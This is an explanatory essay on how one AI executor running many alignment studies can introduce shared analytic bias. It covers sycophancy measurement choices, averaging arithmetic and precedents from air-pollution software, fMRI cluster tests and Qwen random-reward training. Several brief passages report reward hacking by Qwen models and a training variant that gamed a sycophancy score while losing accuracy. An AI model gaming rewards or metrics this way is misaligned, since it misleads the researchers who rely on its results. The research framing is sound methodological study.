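# Correlated analytic defaults when one AI system runs many alignment studies

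## Scattered bias and shared bias in a body of studies

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Much of this work consists of experiments in which a researcher trains or prompts a language model, measures its behaviour and reports a number. Other people use many such numbers to judge whether a method works or a system is safe to use. AI models can now carry out entire studies of this kind, from the design and code to the written conclusion.

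Until recently, the studies in any field came from many people with different habits of analysis. If one AI system carries out most of a field's studies, the same habits shape all of the studies it runs, and fifty of them that agree may provide much less evidence than fifty independent studies would.

A one-sentence brief for a study might be to train a model with a certain method and test whether this reduces sycophancy, the model's habit of agreeing with its user even when the user is wrong. Whoever runs the study still has to choose a test set, a *judge model* (an AI model that grades or reviews another model's output), a baseline, a rule for excluding responses, a number of random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a run) and a rule for what counts as success.

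Each of these is a *fork*, a point in a study where two or more choices are defensible. A *specification* is one complete set of choices, with one made at every fork in the study. Six forks with only two options each give 64 specifications.

### How much hangs on each fork

The test set alone can decide the answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open models. One stage was instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with good responses. They used three published tests:

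- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Scores fell in all three models between the base model (the model after its first training on raw text) and the end of instruction tuning. For the model SmolLM3 they went from 65.9 to 53.4 percent.
- A test by Perez and colleagues counts agreement with opinions that the user has stated. Scores rose in all three models, for SmolLM3 from 71.4 to 91.8 percent.
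- ELEPHANT looks for flattery and evasion in personal advice. Scores rose again in all three, for SmolLM3 from 41.2 to 76.6 percent.

The choice of baseline can also flip the sign of the measured effect. SmolLM3 went through an extra stage, called mid-training, between the base model and instruction tuning, and its SycEval score after that stage was only 24.5 percent. Instruction tuning more than doubled that score but left it 12.5 points below the base model's. The mid-training checkpoint isolates the effect of instruction tuning better, but a researcher could defend either baseline.

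The details of a test can also change its result. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the median model of thirteen mirrored the user's view on 50.0 percent of topics when the user asked for its opinion, and on 78.9 percent when the user argued without asking. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Gupta, Jindal and colleagues audited a published SycEval finding that models give in more to an objection raised before they answer than to one raised afterwards. At the two weakest levels of objection, only the earlier objection named a specific answer. When both named one, models gave in more to the later objection in three of five model conditions.

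AI judges are another source of error. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared an AI judge with human raters on 73 responses. The judge raised no false alarms but missed three of the nine responses that the humans had found sycophantic. The human ratings were a weak standard, though, because the raters' average agreement on a five-point scale was 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports judge disagreement over tutoring replies of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9.3 percent for Claude 4.5, mostly where a reply mixes empathy with correction. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, GPT-5 Mini matched human scores more closely on its own answers than on those of Gemini 3 Flash. The paper interprets this as self-preference, but a judge's greater accuracy on its own answers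 is weak evidence of favouritism.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, ran almost exactly the experiment described above. Their method rewards a model for answers that are more common among many responses to the same question than those responses predicted. With SmolLM3, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23 to 4 percent. They disclosed their analytic choices. They trained each configuration once, with one seed, and computed the sycophancy score only over questions where software could parse both answers. For one of the five base models, they picked the checkpoint by hand. On three of the five, sycophancy under the ordinary prompt rose slightly. Of the 166 significance tests in the paper, 77 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

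One of Mytsyk and colleagues' failed variants drove the model to give the same answer whatever the user said. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so its sycophancy score improved by a statistically significant 24 points under one prompt. Its accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points. The researchers caught this because they also tracked accuracy, but an executor that judged success only by the sycophancy score would have accepted the variant.

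The number of seeds needed varies from study to study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs that differed only in their seed came out as much as 7.7 points apart in accuracy, a larger difference than any change of data or training recipe in the study made. The paper had to drop five conclusions that were already written down. But in *Not Just RLHF* (2026), the main sycophancy result varied by about 2 points across three seeds, while the gaps between the conditions of interest were 15 and 30 points.

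Some analytic choices don't change a study's conclusion. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) raised the threshold for calling a response misaligned from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after training stayed the same in every task and model.

### Defaults that push one way

An *executor* is the person, team or AI agent that carries out a study. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions at each one. It works inside a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and rules for a task. A *model family* is a set of AI models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights, such as Anthropic's Claude models. An executor's *analytic default* is the choice it usually makes at a fork that the instructions do not settle.

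Some defaults push results in the same direction across studies. If a model caves on 20 percent of its attempts at a question, an executor that samples twenty responses will find this. As Gupta and colleagues point out, an executor that takes only the model's single most likely response will record no caving, and it will make the same error on every model that caves on a minority of attempts. Similarly, an executor might always use a judge that misses a third of sycophantic replies, as the judge in the Gemini audit did on a small sample. It would then measure a real fall from 30 to 15 percent as a fall from 20 to 10, and every training method it tests would look weaker than it is.

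*Shared bias* is an error in the same direction across studies, caused by their executors having the same default. *Scatter* is the variation in results from run to run. Averaging many runs reduces scatter, but it does not reduce shared bias if the runs all have the same default.

Human executors differ in their defaults, often widely. The evidence comes from *many-analyst studies*, in which independent executors answer the same question from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-one teams returned numerical results, from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative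 and 16.9 percent were significantly positive. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, since some drew two. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 common decisions in the teams' work, but these decisions and the researchers' characteristics together left 95.2 percent of the variance in the estimates unexplained.

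### The arithmetic of averaging

A small model shows what is lost when one executor replaces many. Suppose n studies all estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a training method on sycophancy, and a reader takes their average. Each result is a sum of four parts:

result = truth + c + b + e

Here c is a bias common to all executors, and b is the executor's own bias, the amount by which its defaults push its results beyond c. The last term, e, is scatter. Across executors b averages zero and has variance t², and e averages zero and has variance s². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, t or s, is in the same unit as the result.)

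Averaging treats the parts differently. The truth and c are in every result, so both come through whole. Scatter is fresh in each study, so its variance in the average drops to s²/n, whoever did the work. The executor's own bias depends on who that was:

- With n independent executors there are n separate values of b. They partly cancel, and their variance in the average is t²/n.
- With one executor the same b sits in every result. The average contains all of it, with variance t².
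- With k model families sharing the work equally there are k values of b, and the variance is t²/k.

Suppose, for illustration, that t is 0.3, s is 0.6 and n is 50. If 1.0 represents ten percentage points on a sycophancy test, an executor's defaults typically shift a result by three points and chance shifts it by six. With one executor, the error variance is t² + s²/n = 0.09 + 0.36/50 = 0.0972, and the typical error is its square root, 0.31.

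| Who runs the 50 studies | Error variance, leaving out c | Typical error | Effective number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty independent executors | (t² + s²)/n | 0.095 | 50 |
| Three families, equal shares | t²/k + s²/n | 0.19 | 12 |
| One executor | t² + s²/n | 0.31 | 4.6 |

The last column gives the *effective number of studies*, which is the number of independent studies that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. It equals the error variance of a single study (t² + s², or 0.45) divided by the error variance of the average. For the one executor, it is 0.45/0.0972, or 4.6.

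More studies by the same executor hardly raise the effective number, which approaches (t² + s²)/t², or 5 here, as n grows. Going from fifty studies to five thousand would add less than half a study's worth of information. With three families, the limit is 15.

A reader of the fifty studies would see no sign of this, because the executor's own bias is the same in every study and only scatter makes the results differ. The reader would divide 0.6 by the square root of 50 and report a typical error of 0.085, but the real one is 0.31. A 95 percent confidence interval built on the smaller number would contain the true value only about 41 percent of the time, even with c at zero. This matters for safety assessments that combine many studies. With fifty independent executors, the differences between their biases would add to the spread of the results, so the reader's error estimate would include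 them.

Adding executors does not remove the common bias, c. If c were 0.3, fifty independent executors would have a typical error of 0.31, the same as one executor with no common bias. The size of c also depends on which executors are in the pool. A habit that all AI models share and people lack is part of c when only AI models run the studies. If people run some of the studies too, the habit becomes a difference between executors and can show up in the spread of results.

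The model's assumption that an executor's bias is the same in every study is plainly too strong. When Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the user's objection into the original question, caving rose by 19.0 points in one language model and fell by 7.8 in another. An executor that always put that instruction in the same place would therefore overestimate caving in some language models and underestimate it in others. The part of its bias that changes from study to study behaves like scatter and averages out, so only the constant part counts towards t.

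### How large are t and c?

Nobody yet knows the value of t for AI executors, and it makes a great difference. If t were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the single executor's typical error would be 0.13, and its fifty studies would be as informative as 21.5 independent ones.

There is some evidence that t is above zero. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four AI models analyse three datasets in nearly 5,000 runs. Runs differed widely in their estimates and often in their conclusions, so scatter was large. How often the runs supported the hypothesis also depended on the prompt and on the model, with the model's effect substantial on two of the datasets and smaller on the third. Support rates differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, so the instructions in a harness, and not only the model, can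 shift an executor's results. None of the datasets came from an alignment experiment, though, and a value of t estimated from data on red cards in football is hard to apply to sycophancy tests.

The common bias is harder to measure. The spread among executors' results is evidence about t, but a bias they all share doesn't add to that spread, so detecting it requires a known right answer. The evidence so far is at best a hint. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two coding agents, and on one outcome both differed from the human teams in the same direction.

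It is also unclear how well human biases cancel. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the headline result of the immigration study, which seems to show biases in every direction, mixes differences between teams with differences among a single team's results. The teams had also tested several hypotheses, since the data offered two measures of immigration and six of policy support, and most estimates were in a narrow band around zero, in line with an earlier published null result. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had set out to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem to suit it, rather than to replicate earlier findings. That is a fair defence of their design, but Engzell's first point still holds for the model here, because taking the whole spread of the 1,253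 estimates as t would overstate t.

The cluster around zero is also ambiguous, because the teams' biases may have cancelled or the teams may have shared a bias toward zero. Every team began by reproducing the same earlier study, which had found a null result, and Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, acknowledge that this first task may have influenced the teams' later work. A bias from a shared starting point would affect all 73 teams, so having many teams would not reduce it.

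Borjas and Breznau's main claim was that researchers' politics shaped their estimates. Before the analysis, participants had said whether immigration laws should be stricter or looser. After adjustment for discipline, experience and team size, teams that favoured immigration produced estimates 0.085 higher than teams that opposed it, roughly the distance from the 16th percentile of results to the 63rd. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Borjas and Breznau reported in City Journal that half of the participants wanted looser laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. If opinions affect estimates, a profession that leans one way has a shared bias, and recruiting more teams from it would not reduce that bias.

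Later work casts serious doubt on that finding, however. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of one variable effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In their wider check, quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the ideology effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of 84 specifications. The three exceptions were the original specification and two close variants of it.

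So the immigration data give no solid reason to think that politics biased the teams as a group, but they also don't show that human biases cancel. Researchers might share many traits besides their opinion about immigration, and people who took the same courses and read the same papers can share a default that has nothing to do with politics. The typical error of 0.095 in the top row of the table is therefore a best case for human research. A shared human bias of 0.2 would raise it to 0.22 and remove most of the advantage over a single AI executor with no shared bias.

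## Shared software and shared test models that biased many human-run studies

Human researchers have shared biases before, and in a few cases later work has traced the cause. In air-pollution research, brain imaging and the training of language models to reason, many separate teams relied on the same software, statistical assumption or test model, and their errors were in the same direction.

### A default setting in air-pollution research

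From the early 1990s, dozens of studies compared daily deaths in a city with the level of particles in its air on the same day or the days just before. The effect is small, well under one percent more deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. Season and weather affect pollution and mortality too, so an analysis has to remove their influence. The most popular method was the generalized additive model (GAM), a form of regression that fits a flexible curve to each such influence. From the mid-1990s, many researchers ran it with the gam function in the statistics package S-PLUS.

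The software fits a GAM by repeatedly re-estimating each part of the model from whatever the other parts leave unexplained, until the results barely change. The user can set how small the change must be before the program stops and how many rounds it may take. In version 3.4 of S-PLUS, the defaults were a change below 0.001 or ten rounds. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues showed in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies* (2002) that these defaults could stop the calculation too early when the effect was small and the model contained at least two flexible curves, as was usually the case in air-pollution studies.

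The order of the steps probably explains why the program overestimated the pollution effect. In the algorithm as Dominici and colleagues describe it, every effect starts at zero and the program estimates the pollution effect first. It therefore begins by attributing to pollution all changes in deaths that track pollution, including those caused by season or weather. Later rounds gradually correct this, but a program that stops early leaves part of the error in place. This explanation fits their findings that the error grew as pollution tracked season and weather more closely, and that weaker control for season raised the estimate for Pittsburgh from 0.51 to 0.73 percent.

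To measure the error, Dominici and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial death records for Pittsburgh with a known pollution effect. They also reanalysed the real data from 90 large US cities in the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study. For comparison, they used a generalized linear model (GLM), which fits simpler curves and does not need the same repeated cycle.

| Method | Overestimate in the Pittsburgh simulation | Extra deaths per 10 micrograms, 90 cities | Standard error |
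|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, default settings | 36% | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| GAM, strict settings | 7% | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| GLM | 2% | 0.21% | 0.06 |

The default settings therefore made the 90-city estimate about 50% larger than the strict settings did. The difference of 0.14 is nearly three times the original estimate's standard error, because pooling 90 cities had reduced the random error but not the bias from the default settings. In a second simulation covering all 90 cities, all 100 pooled estimates made with the default settings were above the true value.

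Experts can disagree about the analytic choice behind the gap between 0.27 and 0.21 percent, but not about whether to stop a calculation before it has finished. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, warned against treating any one model as correct, and the GLM gave 0.31 percent with weaker control for season. Every version of the analysis still found strong evidence that particle pollution raises mortality, so the default distorted the size of the effect but not its direction.

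The setting affected much of the field. Bell, Samet and Dominici (2004), in *Time-Series Studies of Particulate Matter*, counted more than 80 studies of particles and mortality published since 1996. About 70 percent used GAMs, quite likely with the default settings. Only five of 35 earlier studies had used GAMs.

The Health Effects Institute, which had sponsored the 90-city study, published a wider reanalysis as *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). It covered the 90-city project and other studies selected by the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to the World Health Organization's summary, the US project's mortality estimates fell by 40 to 50 percent and its estimates for hospital admissions by 8 to 19 percent. Estimates from the other studies tended to fall by less, and European results for respiratory admissions hardly changed. The same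 default produced a large bias in some studies and almost none in others.

Pagano (2002), in *Computers don't make mistakes, people do*, told a mailing list of statisticians that the mistake took five years to discover. The Johns Hopkins University team behind the 90-city analysis found it in their own work while testing how sensitive their results were to details of the model. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that environmental epidemiologists had routinely used the default settings until then. Ramsay and colleagues found that the same function could also understate the standard errors. Researchers who used it for a single city could therefore report an effect that was too large with too much confidence. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie report in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* that the discovery delayed a review of the evidence on particles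 that the EPA was then finishing.

Comparing results between methods probably would not have exposed the problem sooner on its own. A WHO table, reproduced in GreenFacts' *Summary estimates for studies of PM10 and daily mortality*, separates single-city studies by method. The average effect was 0.68 percent across 61 estimates from GAMs and 0.55 percent across 26 estimates from other methods. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and the two groups also covered different cities.

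The air-pollution literature also gives a reason to have one executor run every analysis. Bell and colleagues report a comparison between 21 individual studies and the 90-city project before its reanalysis. In the individual studies, 93 percent of results showed a positive association, and 79 percent of those were statistically significant. In the 90-city project, the figures were 72 and 13 percent. Part of the gap in significance may reflect how much data each city had, but selective publication is also a likely cause, since separate teams could choose not to publish uninteresting results. A single team that analysed every city to one plan and published every result avoided that bias, but it also applied its own default to all 90 cities. A single AI executor could avoid the same bias if somebody published all of its results, but it would likewise apply its own default to every study.

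### Three brain-imaging packages with one assumption

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A typical scan covers roughly 50,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. As *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, this many tests will produce many false positives by chance, but the standard strict correction treats neighbouring voxels as independent and so misses real effects. Researchers therefore often look for clusters of adjacent voxels that all pass a first threshold, then test whether a cluster is larger than chance would produce.

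The smoother the noise, the more often large clusters appear by chance, because neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. The three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, came from different research groups, but their standard cluster tests all assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, the correlation falls more slowly at long distances, and the noise is smoother in some parts of the brain than in others. Chance clusters are therefore often larger than the formulas allow for, and the packages count too many of them as real.

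Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, measured the consequences using scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran about three million group analyses as though the people had been performing tasks, so any effect detected was a false positive. A sound test at the 5 percent level should produce false positives in 5 percent of such analyses. With some settings, the packages produced them in up to 70 percent. The rates were highest when the first threshold was loose. Tests of single voxels stayed within the 5 percent limit, so the problem was in the cluster tests. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data instead of assuming a shape for the noise, also produced far fewer false positives.

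Researchers had used cluster tests of this type since the 1990s, but nobody had checked them on real data at anything like this scale. AFNI also had a bug that inflated its false positives for 15 years, until its developers fixed it in 2015. In the averaging model, the bug was part of b, the bias of one executor or tool, and the shape assumption was part of c, the bias common to all. A careful comparison of AFNI with the other two packages might have revealed the bug, but it could not have revealed the shape assumption, because all three packages made it.

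The 70 percent figure is the chance, under the worst settings, of finding at least one false cluster in an analysis with no real effect. It is a poor guide to the share of published findings that are wrong. The original paper also overstated how much work was at risk, saying that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. A published correction replaced that number with a vaguer phrase. Nichols later estimated in a blog post that about 3,500 papers had used the worst-affected kind of analysis.

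Other researchers questioned the test itself. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results depend heavily on the spatial resolution to which software resamples each scan before analysis. Eklund and colleagues, whose study had exposed an unexamined assumption, had themselves left this setting at its default of two millimetres without examining it. Another objection was that peculiarities of the made-up task designs had produced the high rates.

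Eklund's group answered the second objection in *Cluster failure revisited* by testing new designs, including some that varied at random from person to person. The false-positive rates were essentially the same, and the group still attributed them to the slow fall in correlation and the uneven smoothness. The slow fall also appears when the scanner images a test object instead of a person, so brain activity cannot be its only source. AFNI's developers have since added a method that allows for slowly falling correlations and, later, another that performs even better.

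A researcher who found a cluster with SPM and confirmed it with FSL would have gained some protection against a bug in SPM, but very little against the main source of error, which was an assumption the two packages shared. AI models from different developers might also share an assumption if they learned statistics from the same books and papers, so confirming a result with a second developer's model might not catch the error.

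### Random rewards and the Qwen models

In the third case, the researchers shared test models. Since early 2025, many papers have reported ways to improve language models' mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning. Usually, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Much of this work used the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and measured progress on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This was a sensible choice for any single paper because the model was free, small and good at mathematics.

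Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards that carried no information about whether an answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, two model families from other developers, improved little or got worse when trained the same way. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same set-up and also found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for a Llama model or harmed it.

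This pushes results upward for almost any method tested. If a paper proposed a new reward, trained only this model and reported a gain of 20 points, a reward assigned by coin toss could have produced the same gain. Many teams could then confirm one another's success while learning very little about their methods. Shao and colleagues exposed the problem within about a year of the model's release in September 2024 by running a control with a worthless reward and then trying other model families.

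Researchers still disagree about why random rewards worked. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. Random rewards should push the model equally in all directions, so that the pushes cancel, but clipping favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which usually helps it with mathematics, so strengthening this habit raised its score.

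*Reasoning or Memorization* instead attributes the random-reward gains to contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's earlier training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the model was released.

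The starting score also affects how much a model appears to improve. *Reasoning or Memorization* found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's request, sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen's base models. A researcher who uses the template to measure the starting score will therefore probably underestimate what the model can already do, and some of the later improvement will only be recovered accuracy. In the same experiments, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only marginally from reinforcement learning. This is another example of the baseline fork, and researchers who made the same choice with the same model would all have inflated their results.

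A third explanation is that stronger models from any developer can benefit from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also challenges the contamination account, because none of the paper's training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This rebuttal is weak because it relies on the developer's own list, and clean training problems would not explain how the model could complete half of the test questions from memory.

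More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends on what a model can nearly do already. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took a partly trained version of OLMo-2 and continued training it on random text with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem surrounded the random text, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's interpretation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. If so, the difference between Qwen and other model families in the original experiment was partly due to the conditions in which researchers tested them.

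*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unsettled because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Under any of these explanations, a shared test model can bias a literature, and the direction of the bias depends on the research question. The review also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in the reward instead of doing the task, even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. A group that studied reward hacking only in that Llama model could underestimate the risk, however many experiments it ran.

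### Which case is closest to a shared AI executor

The S-PLUS case is the closest of the three to an AI system running many studies. The epidemiologists chose their own cities, data and questions, but a default setting that few of them had thought about still affected their results. An AI executor's analytic defaults would affect a field's studies in much the same way, but at many more decision points. The makers of S-PLUS corrected the default for all later users at once when they tightened the stopping rule in version 6.1. An update to an AI model could also correct a known default, but it could introduce a new one into every study that follows.

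An AI executor's defaults are harder to correct than gam's were. Four numbers in the software controlled when gam stopped, and anyone could change them and rerun the old data. No manual lists an AI executor's defaults, and some of them change with the wording of a prompt. In an alignment experiment, a default may also have determined which data exist, for instance by fixing which model the executor trained and for how long. Correcting it would then mean repeating the experiment. However, a researcher can run an AI executor many times with different instructions, which is hardly practical with 80 teams of epidemiologists.

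The brain-imaging case is a better guide to what happens when a field runs its studies with several AI systems that share an assumption. In that situation, a method that does not need the assumption, such as the permutation test, would help more than adding a system from another vendor.

The Qwen case differs from both because the bias comes from the model being studied, so it would affect human and AI executors alike. Even a flawless analysis of the MATH-500 scores would not have removed it. A shared AI executor could still cause this kind of problem by choosing the same convenient test model whenever the instructions leave the choice open.

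About 30 percent of the air pollution studies published since 1996 had not used generalized additive models (GAMs). When the fault in the gam function was discovered, Bell and colleagues could check the main conclusion against those studies as well as the reanalysed ones, and it held. If one AI system had run every study in a field, researchers would have no such separate group of studies to check against.

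## Two coding agents repeat a 73-team study of immigration and welfare

One way to find an AI system's analytic defaults is to have it repeat a study many times, then compare the runs with one another and with human work. The immigration study suits this because 73 human teams have already answered its question from the same data. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, AI models that can read files and write and run programs. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each completed the study 20 times, from research plan to written conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs.

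Both agents received the same prompt. They wrote a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis, then carried it out. They then had to conclude either that the evidence supports the hypothesis, that it does not, or that the data cannot test it. The data came from five rounds of an international survey between 1985 and 2016. Respondents had said whether government should be responsible for jobs, health care, old-age support, unemployment support, income redistribution and housing. The researchers drew 20 of the human teams at random for comparison.

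Parts of this set-up could make the runs agree even if the agents had no strong defaults. The agents read in their prompt that an earlier study had found no general effect and that they should focus on advanced welfare states. They could search the web, although their instructions were not to consult published results. The human teams' workflow is also public, so it may have been in both models' training data.

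### How varied the analyses were

The study compares executors by their estimates and methods. Each estimate is an *average marginal effect*, which is the change in support for social policy that a statistical model predicts for a one-unit rise in immigration, averaged over the respondents. The researchers express it in standard deviations so that results on different scales are comparable.

To compare methods, they recorded which of 174 possible choices each specification included, such as a certain control variable or country. The *Jaccard similarity* of two specifications is the number of choices they share divided by the number that at least one of them includes. If two specifications include 40 choices each and share 25, they include 55 different choices between them, so their similarity is 25/55, or 0.45. If they share 33, it is 0.70. About 40 of the coded choices only record whether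 a particular country is in the sample, so the measure gives a lot of weight to which countries are included.

| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative estimates | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Estimates indistinguishable from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
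| Median similarity within the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Median similarity to human specifications | about 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Claude Code's runs each contained between 14 and 107 specifications, and Codex's between 2 and 58. These counts are a poor measure of variety, because an agent can fit one model and then repeat it with small changes. About a third of the human specifications were identical to at least one other human specification, and the proportions within each agent's specifications were similar. However, the largest set of identical specifications had 3 members for the humans, 17 for Codex and 18 for Claude Code.

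Claude Code's specifications were as varied as the human ones, as measured by Jaccard similarity. This is the study's best evidence against a collapse into uniform methods. The paper also claims that Codex matched human diversity, but that claim is based mainly on Codex and the humans having a similar number of specifications. The specifications in a typical Codex pair were much more alike than those in a typical human pair.

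The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The researchers compared whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Neither agent differed significantly from the humans on jobs, unemployment support or income redistribution. Codex differed on old-age support (0.31), and Claude Code differed on health care (0.35) and housing (0.21).

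The table also shows that 84 percent of Claude Code's statistically significant estimates were negative, compared with 53 percent in the human sample and 60 percent for Codex. A reader who looked only at significant results would find more support for the hypothesis in Claude Code's work than in the human teams'. Yet the two agents' mean estimates both rounded to −0.008 standard deviations. Both agents could be nearly right, or they could share a bias. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because nobody knows the true effect.

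Fifteen influential methodological decisions explained 22 percent of the variation among estimates within a Codex run, but only about 1 percent within a Claude Code run. A fixed default for one of those decisions would therefore shift Codex's results fairly predictably. Claude Code's wide range of methods seems to have made little difference to its estimates, at least at the level of detail that the coding captures.

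A second experiment shows that an agent does not have a stable default at every fork. The researchers asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the original 2014 study of immigration and social policy, by Brady and Finnigan. With the original code, both succeeded every time, apart from a misprint in the published table. Without it, they rarely matched the published figures exactly, because the article left out four details about preparing the data, such as how to treat a code for missing income. Different runs of the same agent filled these gaps differently, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents, a kind of variation that counts as scatter in the averaging model.

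### Habits the agents have in common

The median similarity between a Claude Code specification and a Codex one was 0.55, compared with 0.38 between Claude Code's and the humans' and 0.45 between Codex's and the humans'. Claude Code's specifications were also more similar to Codex's than to one another. This pattern could arise if the agents shared a common core of choices, with Codex staying near it and Claude Code varying more around it. If so, adding the second developer's agent brought in fewer new methods than one would expect from an agent developed separately.

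These similarity figures are approximate. The codes for human specifications came from the original study's dataset, while software extracted the agents' choices by searching their files for patterns, so some of the gap between agents and humans could come from the coding. The software clearly made some mistakes. It recorded a verdict of support for 61 percent of Claude Code's specifications, but when researchers read the conclusions, they found that only 2 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis. Two runs could have contained at most a fifth of the specifications.

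With that caution, the agents' specifications shared some habits that were rare in the human ones. The coding shows that both agents controlled for national income per person in every specification, compared with about 8 percent of the human ones. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 84 percent of its specifications and Claude Code in 60 percent, compared with about 8 percent for the humans. Human specifications also contained 32 choices that neither agent made, such as including six Eastern European countries.

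The human teams are not a neutral standard, however. They had all first reproduced Brady and Finnigan's study, which used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression appeared in 62 percent of human specifications, 18 percent of Claude Code's and none of Codex's. The agents read about the reproduction phase in their prompt but did not carry it out. Part of the difference between agents and humans may therefore reflect a habit the humans picked up from reproducing the same study.

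Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries:

- Half of Claude Code's runs and 30 percent of Codex's used Brady and Finnigan's set of 13 rich democracies. A quarter of the human teams did.
- Eastern European countries appeared in 10 percent of Claude Code's runs, 5 percent of Codex's and 25 percent of the human teams' analyses.
- Nearly all available countries appeared in 10, 5 and 15 percent respectively.

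The request to focus on advanced welfare states may explain much of this, but a default that depends on the prompt can still bias a whole literature if every study uses a similar prompt. With 20 runs per agent, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is a single run.

The composite scale, which combines several survey questions into one measure of support, was the only outcome on which both agents differed significantly from the humans. The distances were 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.35 for Codex, and both agents differed in the same direction. In an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues explain that both agents produced a narrower distribution, with more estimates near the centre. This is evidence of a shared habit, but it does not show that both agents pushed the average estimate up or down, so it is weaker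 evidence for a common bias than the phrase "same direction" suggests.

The proposed explanation is that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while human teams followed different theories about which questions belong together. The decision table provides some evidence for this. In 24 percent of the human specifications, the team used a statistical technique such as factor analysis to build or test its measure of support. The software found no such technique in either agent's work.

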